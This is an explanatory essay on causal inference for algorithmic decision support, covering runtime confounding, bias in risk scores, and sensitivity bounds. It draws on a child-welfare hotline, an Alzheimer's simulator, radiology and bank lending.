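An organisation may be able to afford only some of the withheld features. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, each candidate feature has a cost in the same units as the reward. For every set of features within the budget, the developer learns a rule on the first part of the data, then picks the set with the highest estimated value after costs. On the second part, the developer estimates how much this rule gains over the runtime rule. If the gain exceeds the cost, the organisation collects the features, and otherwise it deploys the runtime rule. A more cautious version collects the features only if the whole confidence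 interval for the net gain is above zero.

In the example, a usable version of the call is worth 0.04 per case to the hotline, or 40% of the cost it assigns to an investigation.

Considering many sets adds little statistical error, because the bound grows only with $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of affordable sets. Ten candidate features make 1,024 sets, for which this factor is about 2.6. The computation grows much faster, since the developer has to learn a separate rule for each set. Considering features one at a time takes less computation but can miss pairs that are useful only together.

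### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first simulated repeated yes-or-no decisions with 20 runtime features and 3 withheld ones. The main experiments had 8,000 cases and five decisions per case. They compared their method with a doubly robust method that discards the withheld features and one that can also use them in deployment.

When the withheld features didn't influence past decisions, all three methods produced rules of similar value. As that influence grew, the method that discarded these features produced worse rules, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The corrected method's rules stayed close in value to those learned with full information. Its intervals were more reliable, although their coverage fell below 95% in some settings even without confounding.

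The budget procedure was tested on a modified simulation in which only two of the three withheld features affected rewards directly. When features were cheap, the procedure often bought two, and it bought fewer as the price rose. The average net gain was positive over a wide range of prices but slightly negative at some intermediate ones.

#### The Alzheimer's simulator

The second test used *ADCB*, a simulator of Alzheimer's patients that Kinyanjui and Johansson (2022) built from data on 870 real people. At each of five visits, a simulated patient receives one of seven drug treatments or none. The reward is the negative of a cognitive test score that runs from 0 to 85, where higher scores are worse. Kim and colleagues withheld six features: a short test of mental state (MMSE), four biomarkers and the disease subtype. They used 20,000 patients to learn the rules and another 20,000 to evaluate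 them.

Correcting for runtime confounding made little difference here, but one of the missing features was valuable:

| Feature added at runtime | Average gain in value | 95% interval | How often the procedure chose it at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease subtype | 6.05 | 5.58 to 6.53 | 58.7% |
| FDG | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 | 0% |
| AV45 | −0.03 | −0.14 to 0.07 | 0% |
| MMSE | −0.10 | −0.20 to 0.00 | 0% |
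| PTAU | −0.13 | −0.26 to 0.01 | 1.1% |
| TAU | −0.14 | −0.29 to 0.01 | 0% |

The simulator's design explains both results. Treatment choices depend on a patient's demographics, earlier treatments and two cognitive scores, one of which is the MMSE. The other score and past rewards stayed available at runtime, so withholding the MMSE probably hid little about why patients received their treatments. Subtype doesn't directly influence treatment choices, but Kinyanjui and Johansson made it the only feature that changes how well each drug works, so none of the other five features could help much in choosing a drug.

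The procedure therefore found the right feature, but the test can't show which measurements would help real patients. The simulator's two subtypes come from a statistical model of the ratio between two proteins, and Kinyanjui and Johansson call this a simple model of how treatment effects vary. Without discounting, a gain of 6.05 over five visits is about 1.2 points per visit on the 85-point scale.

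The last column shows that the procedure can easily miss useful information. Subtype was free and clearly valuable, yet the cautious version chose it in only 58.7% of runs and kept the runtime rule in 40.2%, even with 20,000 patients for evaluation. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't show that a feature is worthless.

The rule learned with subtype alone did slightly better than the rule learned with all six withheld features, probably because the other five didn't help and made learning harder. Comparing the runtime rule only with a rule that uses every feature can therefore understate the value of the best single feature.

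#### Long horizons and cautious rules

Each additional decision multiplies the weights. In the example with three monthly reviews, only 4 of the 500 serious cases are screened out every time, so each gets a weight of 125. The constant $C$ in the bound on the learned rule's shortfall grows similarly, with terms up to $\eta^{-T}$ for $T$ decisions.

In the first simulation, propensities could be as low as 0.1, so with five decisions and no discounting the largest term is 100,000. Dividing by $\sqrt{8{,}000}$ gives more than 1,000, but the total reward can't exceed 5. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at that sample size, and the case for the method there depends on the simulation results.

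Kim and colleagues kept the weights manageable by restricting the rules. In the first simulation, they limited the size of the coefficients so that a rule couldn't respond too sharply to any one feature. In the Alzheimer's test, they fixed half of each treatment probability at that treatment's average share in past practice and let the rule adjust only the other half. The full-information rules had the same restrictions, so the measured gains are differences between restricted rules. A rule that could use subtype without these restrictions would presumably gain more than 6.05.

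Rules that stay close to past practice are easier to evaluate, and in medicine caution may be desirable anyway. But the restriction excludes rules that depart sharply from what doctors did, even where doctors were consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues leave to future work the settings where overlap shrinks over time. Until someone solves that problem, old records are much better for choosing among modest changes over a few decisions than for justifying a new strategy over many.

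## When the person using the score can see what the system cannot

The hotline worker who reads the score has heard what the caller said, but the model doesn't have that information. Even a perfect estimate of $\nu(v)$ is therefore only a starting point for judging any one family.

### Updating a score by hand

For a yes-or-no outcome, Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

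$$\frac{\mu(v,z)}{1-\mu(v,z)} = \frac{\nu(v)}{1-\nu(v)} \times \frac{p(z \mid Y^a=1, V=v)}{p(z \mid Y^a=0, V=v)}.$$

The last factor, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how much more common $z$ is among cases that would have the bad outcome under decision $a$ than among cases that would not.

In the example of 1,000 referrals, 300 cases would come to harm if screened out, and 250 of them (83%) involve serious allegations. Of the other 700 cases, 250 (36%) do. The ratio of these two rates is 2.33. A score of 0.30 means odds of 0.43, and multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.50, which is the true risk in serious cases. For mild allegations the ratio is 0.26, which gives a probability of 0.10, again the true risk.

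The same update from the biased score of 0.18 gives only 0.339 for a serious case, which can be low enough to change the decision. Suppose, as before, that the agency treats an investigation as equivalent to a 0.10 risk of harm. The biased prediction for investigating a serious case updates to 0.247, and adding 0.10 makes it 0.347. Screening out therefore looks slightly better at 0.339, although the correct figures are 0.30 for investigating and 0.50 for screening out.

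Experienced staff might do better than this with the biased score if they have learned how much a serious allegation matters by seeing what happened to screened-out families. Among those families, 56% of the harmed and 12% of the unharmed had serious allegations, a ratio of 4.56.

| Score | Updated with the ratio for all families (2.33) | Updated with the ratio for screened-out families (4.56) |
|---|---|---|
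| Correct, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Biased, 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The answer is right when the score and the ratio describe the same group of families. An agency that replaces a confounded score with a corrected one should therefore tell staff that the score's meaning has changed. Otherwise, staff who had learned to compensate for the old score will overcorrect the new one.

### Why users need to know what the score leaves out

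A worker who wrongly thinks the score already reflects the call will stay at 0.30 for a serious case. If the score did include the allegation, it would already be 0.50 for a serious case, and a worker who still adjusted for the call would count it twice and arrive at 0.70. In Allegheny County, the right adjustment changed when Version 2 of the tool added allegations as inputs.

Staff may not know which situation they are in. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which call screeners were unsure what information the model had.

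A list of omitted features helps, but it isn't enough, because the runtime features may already reveal part of what the call would add. In the county with 2,000 referrals, half the families have a lighter history, only mild allegations and a risk of 0.10. Across all 2,000, serious allegations are four times as common among cases that would come to harm as among the rest. A worker who applied that ratio to a score of 0.30 would get 0.63 instead of the correct 0.50, because part of the ratio reflects the difference between the two histories, which the score already takes into account.

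Ignoring this overlap is called *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of people who have private information, receive an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly.

The hotline tool shows a rank from 1 to 20, which is the highest across two predicted outcomes and all the children on the referral. Staff can't apply Bayes' rule to this rank without first converting it to a probability, so they have to adjust it by intuition.

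### How well people combine the two

The best field evidence comes from a period after the hotline tool went live when staff sometimes saw the wrong score because faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses 11,802 referrals from before and after deployment to compare staff decisions against both the score they saw and the score they should have seen.

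Staff investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, but their rate for referrals that it should have flagged as the highest risk rose from 58% to 71%. They also often spotted scores that were too low. Among referrals shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the referrals they investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

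This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people can add information a model lacks. Staff could look up the correct administrative records, so they may have been correcting errors in $V$ rather than adding $Z$. They also investigated the highest-risk referrals at about the same rate whatever score they saw, so it is hard to attribute the whole rise from 58% to 71% to the displayed scores. All of them had learned the job without a score, and people trained after deployment might rely on it more.

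The glitch is also easier to notice than confounding bias. A score of 3 for a family with a long record looks wrong to anyone who opens the file. Confounding bias shifts the score for every family with the same history, so no single case looks out of place.

#### Telling people what the model lacks

In a controlled experiment, Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of telling users about information a model lacks. They asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses with a model's help. Participants saw eight features of each house, but the model used only five, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. For the first 12 houses, participants learned the true price after each guess. One group received no notice about the missing features, another received one at the start, and a third also saw a reminder with every house.

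| Notice about missing features | How much closer participants' predictions were to the true price than the model's, on average |
|---|---|
| None | \$17,466 |
| At the start | \$15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | \$20,226 |

People were more accurate than the model in every group, but neither a single notice at the start nor repeated reminders improved their accuracy significantly. The single notice lowered the accuracy of less experienced participants. The repeated reminders led experienced participants, many of whom had previously ignored the model, to combine its prediction with the missing features.

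The result weakens the case for relying on notices alone, but the hotline is a much harder setting. Participants had only eight features and got immediate feedback, so they could work out for themselves what the model was missing. Call workers deal with hundreds of data elements and may never learn what happened to a family they screened out. The notices also left out how much each missing feature should change the prediction, which is the hard part of adjusting it.

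#### Fixed weights and divided work

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something valuable. Suppose a worker correctly judges the risk to be 0.50 in serious cases and 0.10 in mild ones, then averages each figure with the score of 0.30. The results are 0.40 and 0.20, so the worker loses half of what the call added. If the call were too vague to add anything, the right weight on the score would be 100%.

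Evidence from radiology is more discouraging. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. They concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

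A hotline can't easily divide cases like that, since neither the worker nor the tool has all the information, but it could divide the work within each case. The worker would rate the allegation in a structured field, and a model of $\mu(v,z)$ would combine the rating with the family's history. The rating would then be a runtime feature, and the worker would add only what it left out.

### Testing whether people know something useful

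Before designing a system around what staff know, an organisation may want to check that they have useful information the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's isn't enough to show this, because staff can have such information and still make worse decisions overall.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that avoids this problem. The test pairs cases that have the same inputs to the algorithm, then randomly swaps the human decisions within pairs. If people know nothing beyond those inputs, swapping shouldn't make their decisions less accurate on average.

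They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors either admitted or sent home. The standard risk score for these patients uses nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients that matched on all nine, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2 ($p<0.001$), so the doctors knew something the inputs left out. Yet admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with 99%.

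The test's null hypothesis is that decisions and outcomes are independent given the algorithm's inputs. If the decision doesn't affect the outcome, this is the independence that runtime confounding violates. Evidence that staff know something useful is therefore also a reason to doubt any model trained only on the cases they selected, unless the training accounts for what they knew.

#### When decisions change outcomes

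The test assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, which is doubtful even for hospital admission and false for most interventions. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to college advising, which is meant to change outcomes. An adviser's action counts as expert if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information makes the action more helpful. For example, one adviser built a timetable around nearby classrooms for a student whose medical condition made walking long distances impossible.

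They prove that no one can establish this kind of expertise from the algorithm's inputs, the actions and the outcomes alone. If students who received an action later got better grades, the action may have worked, or advisers may have chosen it for students who would have done well anyway. A helpful action could even be linked to worse grades, if advisers offer it mostly to students in trouble. The proof assumes that the context is missing from the data. If the records include it and training ignorability holds, the earlier methods can estimate how each action's effect varies with the context.

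Their data come from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where 520 students received intensive advising supported by risk alerts and 517 received the usual advising. The intensive programme raised the graduation rate by 7%, but it had no significant positive effect at any of the other ten institutions in the trial. Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose interventions from a list of 20. For five of these interventions, the adviser's choice was related to the student's later grades or persistence even after accounting for the administrative data.

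Schechtman and colleagues estimate from this that about two in three interventions were plausibly expert. That is probably closer to an upper limit, since an intervention can pass the test merely by affecting outcomes. Testing 20 interventions at the 5% level would also produce about one false positive per outcome. The advisers' notes are better evidence, because they show advisers responding to money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

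#### Where to ask for human judgement

Human knowledge may be useful only for some cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method that groups cases the available algorithms can't tell apart, then regresses the outcome on the human prediction within each group. In groups where the human prediction adds nothing, it gets a weight of zero.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), and within that group one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients but missed 16% of the sick ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

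Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this point into a general objection to such tests. What a person knows has value only if it changes what someone does. They prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the action the model alone would recommend. In the hotline example, that loss is 0.08 in mild cases and zero in serious ones, which averages to the 0.04 found earlier.

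The idea was tested on five radiologists and five chest conditions, using the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, 11.2% of these cases had no estimated decision value. The figure was 28.3% when missing a disease was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, and 97.4% when a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as missing a disease.

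For a hotline worried about missing a child in danger, the 28.3% figure is more relevant than the more striking last figure. The radiologists also had only the X-ray that the model was given, so the study measures the value of a second opinion more than the value of information the model lacks. Still, an agency with little time for review should use it on families for whom the call could plausibly change the decision.

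### What deployment does to the next training set

Once staff see a score, their decisions depend on it as well as on $V$ and $Z$. If the score is a fixed function of the recorded $V$, this doesn't by itself break training ignorability, because conditioning on $V$ also fixes the score.

Problems arise when the records no longer match the model's original inputs. At the hotline, the person identified as the perpetrator can change as a case develops, so inputs recalculated later may differ from those used for the original score. That score may then reflect information about risk that is missing from the updated record. Similarly, if the agency changes the model at about the time its services improve, pooling the two periods without recording the model version creates confounding.

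The score can also matter for estimating the propensity. Screening out a referral with a placement score of 18 or more requires a supervisor's approval, so the chance of being screened out may drop suddenly at 18. A smooth model based on hundreds of administrative features could easily miss that drop.

An agency should therefore log the score exactly as staff saw it, with the model version, the inputs at that moment and any flag, because reconstructing this record later may be impossible. The researchers who studied the hotline glitch had the scores that staff saw, but couldn't reproduce the fault to work out what the tool would have shown for earlier calls. At Georgia State, the old risk predictions were unavailable, so Schechtman and colleagues had to use the administrative data instead.

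Careless retraining also becomes more dangerous when staff use the score well. Suppose that having both the score and the call helps staff tell cases apart, so they screen out 95% of mild cases and 5% of serious ones. Of the 500 screened-out families, 60 then experience harm. A new treatment-conditional regression would predict 0.12, down from 0.18 and even further below the correct 0.30. The corrected methods would still target 0.30, but each screened-out serious case would need a weight of 20 instead of 5.

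### When a score looks accurate because people acted on it

A model can also appear accurate because its use causes the outcomes it predicts. The main example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

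Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. When the hospital treats everyone, 100 patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model, only 80 survive, but the AUC rises to 0.71.

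The reverse can happen at a hotline. Suppose the county with two histories used to screen out everyone. If it began to investigate the 1,000 families with a score of 0.30, harm would fall from 400 cases to 240, but the AUC would also fall, from 0.66 to 0.55. Someone who monitored only accuracy might withdraw a tool that was protecting children.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. Their rules assume a single yes-or-no feature, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and decisions that follow the score alone. A real hotline meets none of these conditions, so a change in AUC there doesn't show whether the tool helps.

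They also prove that if a model is calibrated on recorded outcomes both before and after deployment, then deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom it had no effect. This result doesn't count against a good estimate of $\nu$, which should stay calibrated for outcomes *under decision $a$* however people use it. But checking this requires the doubly robust evaluation, with propensities estimated from decisions made after deployment.

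Even that check doesn't show whether people decide better with the score than without it. To test this, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial that gives only some caregivers access to the model, then compares patient outcomes between the two groups. A county could run the same kind of trial with call workers, and people would still make every decision. It would need to randomise whole teams, though, because a supervisor who sees scores for one worker's calls may start to judge another worker's calls differently.

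## When the records omit something the decision-makers knew

In the example of 1,000 referrals, the corrected methods give 0.30 because the records include the allegation. They could still be wrong if staff also acted on something nobody wrote down. A screener may have heard fear in the caller's voice, or a doctor may have thought a patient looked frail without noting it. The hotline data that Coston and colleagues used would miss the caller's fear unless it changed the worker's ratings of risk and danger.

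Someone outside the organisation can also hold the missing information. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) studies bank loans, which require both the bank's approval and the applicant's acceptance of the terms. Some applicants decline because a competitor offered them a better loan, and the bank may never find out.

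### Why the records can't reveal the problem

Training ignorability is a claim about outcomes nobody observed. Staff screened out 100 of the serious cases, and 50 of those families came to harm. The corrected methods assume that half of the families in the 400 serious cases staff investigated would also have come to harm if screened out. If the true share were a quarter or three-quarters, the county's records would be the same, because staff did investigate those families. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the true share, and the doubly robust evaluation relies on the same assumption.

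### The bias that remains

Let $U$ be the unrecorded information, and suppose that ignorability would hold given $V$, $Z$ and $U$ together. Write $\mu(v,z,u)$ and $\pi(v,z,u)$ for the outcome regression and propensity that also use $U$. The earlier derivation of the confounding bias then applies within each full record, and averaging over $Z$ gives the bias that the corrected methods leave behind:

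$$b_U(v) = E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu(V,Z,U),\,\pi(V,Z,U) \mid V,Z\big)}{\pi(V,Z)} \,\middle|\, V=v\right].$$

Suppose that half of the callers in serious cases sound frightened, and that staff screen out fewer of those cases.

| Serious cases | Number | Screened out | Risk if screened out | Harmed among the screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller sounds frightened | 250 | 25 | 0.80 | 20 |
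| Caller sounds calm | 250 | 75 | 0.40 | 30 |

The records still show 50 harmed families out of 100, but the true risk in serious cases is 0.60. The risk in mild cases is still 0.10, so the correct prediction for the whole group is 0.35. The corrected methods remove only part of the error here, but their prediction of 0.30 is much closer than the 0.18 from the usual practice.

The correction isn't guaranteed to help. Both predictions use the same outcomes for the 500 screened-out families and differ only in what they assume about the 500 that staff investigated. The usual practice assumes that 18% of the investigated families would have come to harm if screened out. The corrected methods assume 42%, because 400 of the 500 were serious cases. The figure closer to the truth gives the better prediction, so the correction helps if the true figure is above 30%, halfway between the two. In the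 example with the frightened callers, the true figure is 52%, so the correction helps.

Unrecorded information will often bias the usual practice in the same direction as recorded information does. Staff who investigate grave allegations because they fear for the child will probably also investigate when the caller sounds terrified. But suppose staff also investigated some families out of prejudice against how a parent spoke, and those families were safer than their records suggest. The two biases would then partly cancel in the usual practice, and adjusting for the allegation would remove only one of them. If 22% of the investigated families would have come to harm, the correct prediction would be 0.20, and the usual practice would come closer to it than the corrected methods.

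### Recorded features that should stay out of the adjustment

An obvious response is to put every recorded feature into $Z$, but some of them make the prediction worse.

The developer should leave out anything that the decision could have changed. If investigators revise a family's danger rating after a home visit, the revised rating reflects what they found, and screened-out families don't have one. The developer needs the rating as it stood when staff made the decision.

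Including a collider as a feature can bias predictions even when its value predates the decision. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions this problem, called *M-bias*, as an exception to the rule that more features make ignorability more plausible. Suppose calls reach screeners at random, and new screeners screen out 20% of them while experienced ones screen out 80%. Half the families are on a police list that staff can't see. If screened out, these families have a 0.50 risk of harm, and the rest have a 0.10 risk. There is no confounding, so the observed rate of harm among screened-out families, 0.30, is correct.

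Now suppose the software flags a referral if the screener is new *or* the family is on the list, but doesn't tell staff. A flagged family with an experienced screener must be on the list. Experienced screeners screen out most of their calls, so the flagged families that get screened out are riskier than flagged families in general. Adjusting for the flag raises the estimate to 0.35.

Adjusting for features that affect only the decision leaves the target correct when everything else is recorded, but it can magnify the bias from a missing confounder. In the earlier example of serious cases with frightened and calm callers, suppose staff screen out 10% and 30% of them, respectively, in quiet weeks and 70% and 90% in busy ones. If the developer ignores workload, the estimated risk is 0.56, which is 0.04 too low. Adjusting for workload gives 0.50 for quiet weeks and 0.575 for busy ones, an average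 of about 0.54, so the bias grows to 0.06. The gap between frightened and calm callers is 20 points in both kinds of week, but it distorts the sample more when staff screen out few families, because of the denominator in the formula for $b_U(v)$.

### Why richer records can break positivity

Recording more of what staff know makes ignorability more plausible, but it also makes decisions easier to predict, until some are certain. Suppose the county starts to record visible injuries, callers mention one for 100 of the 1,000 families, and staff investigate all 100. No screened-out family then has a recorded injury. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) describes predictions in this situation as pure extrapolation, which can be arbitrarily wrong. Without extrapolating, the county can say only that between 0 and 100 of these families would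 have come to harm if screened out, so $\nu(v)$ is uncertain by 10 percentage points however much data there is. The county could get a single number by leaving the injury out, but it would have to assume that injured children are no different from others with the same record.

Boyer suspects such gaps are common in prediction data because people often assemble one dataset for several purposes without asking who was eligible for treatment.

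D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how demanding positivity becomes as records grow. Suppose both decisions are equally common and every propensity lies between 0.05 and 0.95. If the $p$ recorded features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, their bound becomes

$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\text{difference in the mean of feature } k \text{ between the two decisions}\big| \;\le\; \frac{4.1}{\sqrt p}.$$

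With 10 features, the two groups can differ by up to 1.3 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 features, the limit falls to 0.13, so the decision-makers can hardly have sorted cases on a typical feature. Predicting outcomes under a single decision requires only the lower limit on propensities, but that limit alone gives almost the same bound.

The bound is looser for real records because their features are strongly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues also note that if decisions depended only on a summary of the record, positivity has to hold only for that summary. If staff considered only three of 1,000 features, the other 997 don't affect whether positivity holds. A model that predicts past decisions with more than 95% accuracy is a warning sign, because the propensities then can't all lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

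### Putting bounds on the prediction

If ignorability is doubtful, a developer can report a range. Let $m_1(v,z)$ be the average outcome among cases that received $a$, and let $m_0(v,z)$ be what the average would have been under $a$ among cases that received the other decision. Then

$$\nu(v) = E\big[\,\pi(V,Z)\,m_1(V,Z) + (1-\pi(V,Z))\,m_0(V,Z) \,\big|\, V=v\big].$$

The records supply everything except $m_0$. Ignorability assumes that $m_0 = m_1$, whereas Rambachan and colleagues assume only a limit on how far apart the two can be. One option is to limit the ratio $\Gamma = m_0/m_1$. A ratio of 1.5 means that investigated families would have been 1.5 times as likely to come to harm as screened-out families with the same record.

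In the example, the 90 screened-out families that came to harm contribute 0.09 to the prediction. The investigated families contribute the other 0.21, and only this part depends on the assumption, so $\nu(v) = 0.09 + 0.21\,\Gamma$.

| Assumption about investigated families | Range for $\nu(v)$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| $\Gamma$ between 2/3 and 3/2 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| $\Gamma$ between 1 and 3/2 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
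| $m_0$ within 0.10 of $m_1$ | 0.25 to 0.35 |

The last row follows Zeng and colleagues in limiting the difference instead of the ratio. A difference of 0.10 would double the risk in mild cases but raise it by only a fifth in serious ones, so a ratio seems more natural here.

Even a wide range can be enough to decide whether to investigate. An agency that investigates when the risk exceeds 0.25 would investigate this group unless $\Gamma$ were below 0.76. A $\Gamma$ that low would mean that the families staff chose to investigate were at least 24% safer than screened-out families with the same record, which is hard to believe if staff have any skill at spotting danger.

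The models that Rambachan and colleagues consider can use every recorded feature, but their estimator adapts easily to runtime confounding. The developer computes

$$\hat\varphi_\Gamma = \begin{cases} Y + \Gamma\,\dfrac{1-\hat\pi}{\hat\pi}\,(Y-\hat m_1) & \text{if } A=a,\\[2mm] \Gamma\,\hat m_1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and fits it on $V$ alone, once for each end of the range. With $\Gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary doubly robust pseudo-outcome. As before, the errors of the two first-stage models multiply. In simulations with 500 features and 5,000 cases, the estimator's error was 1.9% above that of an oracle that knew the nuisance functions, compared with 18.4% for a plug-in version.

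One study applied the method to 372,346 loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. The benchmark was a standard model trained on funded loans. The alternative model allowed for the possibility that unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, and predicted the highest risk consistent with that limit. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching models would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

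The same approach gives bounds on a model's performance. The benchmark's squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. For this gap to disappear, unfunded applicants would have to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. (The size of these errors is puzzling. Only 2% of funded loans defaulted, so predicting "no default" for everyone would give an error of about 0.02.)

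For prediction intervals, Barnatchez and colleagues leave this kind of analysis to future work and suggest extending the approach of Zeng and colleagues.

### How strong could the missing factor be?

$\Gamma$ is hard to choose. Many older methods instead limit how strongly the missing confounder influenced past *decisions*. Rambachan and colleagues think that influence is hard to judge when people made the decisions, and they show that several of these methods imply some range for $\Gamma$ anyway. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) argues for modelling the missing confounder explicitly, because this makes the results easier to interpret. This has some appeal for the hotline, where supervisors probably have no opinion about $\Gamma$ but could estimate how often callers sound frightened and how much that changes what staff do.

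Recorded features can provide a benchmark for how strong a missing one might be. If the county had never recorded the allegation, the risk would have been 0.42 for investigated families and 0.18 for screened-out ones, a ratio of 2.33. Allowing for another missing feature of that strength raises the top of the range to 0.51, even after capping the risk in serious cases at 1. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) makes a similar comparison when applying trial results to a new population. It splits the bias into the missing variable's strength and its imbalance between the populations, then compares both with the same quantities for recorded variables.

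Recorded features can be a misleading benchmark for the strength of a missing one if they predict the outcome poorly. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), adjusting for recorded features failed for one of two outcomes of a software change, possibly because of an unobserved confounder. None of the recorded features predicted that outcome well, so they gave little idea of how strong such a confounder might be.

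Sometimes a related outcome is available for everyone. For example, a bank may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 20% of them did, and that 5% of funded applicants defaulted on either the card or the loan but not both. If the same 5% holds for rejected applicants, between 15% and 25% of them would have defaulted on the loan.

### Using lenient and strict decision-makers

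A feature that affects only the decision, like workload in the earlier example, should stay out of $Z$, but it can be valuable for setting bounds. Suppose the software randomly assigns 500 calls to each of two screeners. The lenient one screens out 320 families, of which 64 come to harm, and the strict one screens out 180, of which 26 do.

Because assignment was random, both groups of 500 would have the same risk, apart from chance, if everyone were screened out. The lenient screener's records put that risk between 64/500 and (64 + 180)/500, or 0.13 to 0.49. The strict screener's records give 0.05 to 0.69, which doesn't narrow the range further. The range of 0.13 to 0.49 is narrower than the assumption-free 0.09 to 0.59, and it holds whatever the screeners heard on the phone.

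The width of each range is the share of families that the screener investigated, so the method works best when at least one screener is very lenient. The method assumes that screeners affect the outcome only through the decision, which would be false if the lenient screener also gave callers better advice. It doesn't require a strict screener to investigate every family that a lenient one would. With many screeners, picking the tightest limits favours those that are tight by chance, so the range can come out too narrow.

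### Letting chance decide a few cases

Suppose the county picks 4% of referrals at random and decides each one by a fair coin flip. Every family then has at least a 2% chance of each decision, so positivity holds by design. The families screened out by the coin flip provide the kind of randomised check described earlier.

This would produce enough cases to check a detailed model, but too few to train one. To distinguish a true risk of 0.35 from a prediction of 0.30, at about two standard errors, the county would need around 360 families screened out by lottery, or 18,000 referrals in all. It could then estimate $\Gamma$ instead of guessing it. A risk of 0.35 implies $\Gamma$ is about 1.24. If the county believed the ratio was similar for other histories, it could use that value to adjust their predictions too.

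The lottery, like any randomised check at the hotline, would probably cover only borderline referrals. $\Gamma$ could be quite different among those than in the most serious cases, where staff are likely to rely most on what they hear.
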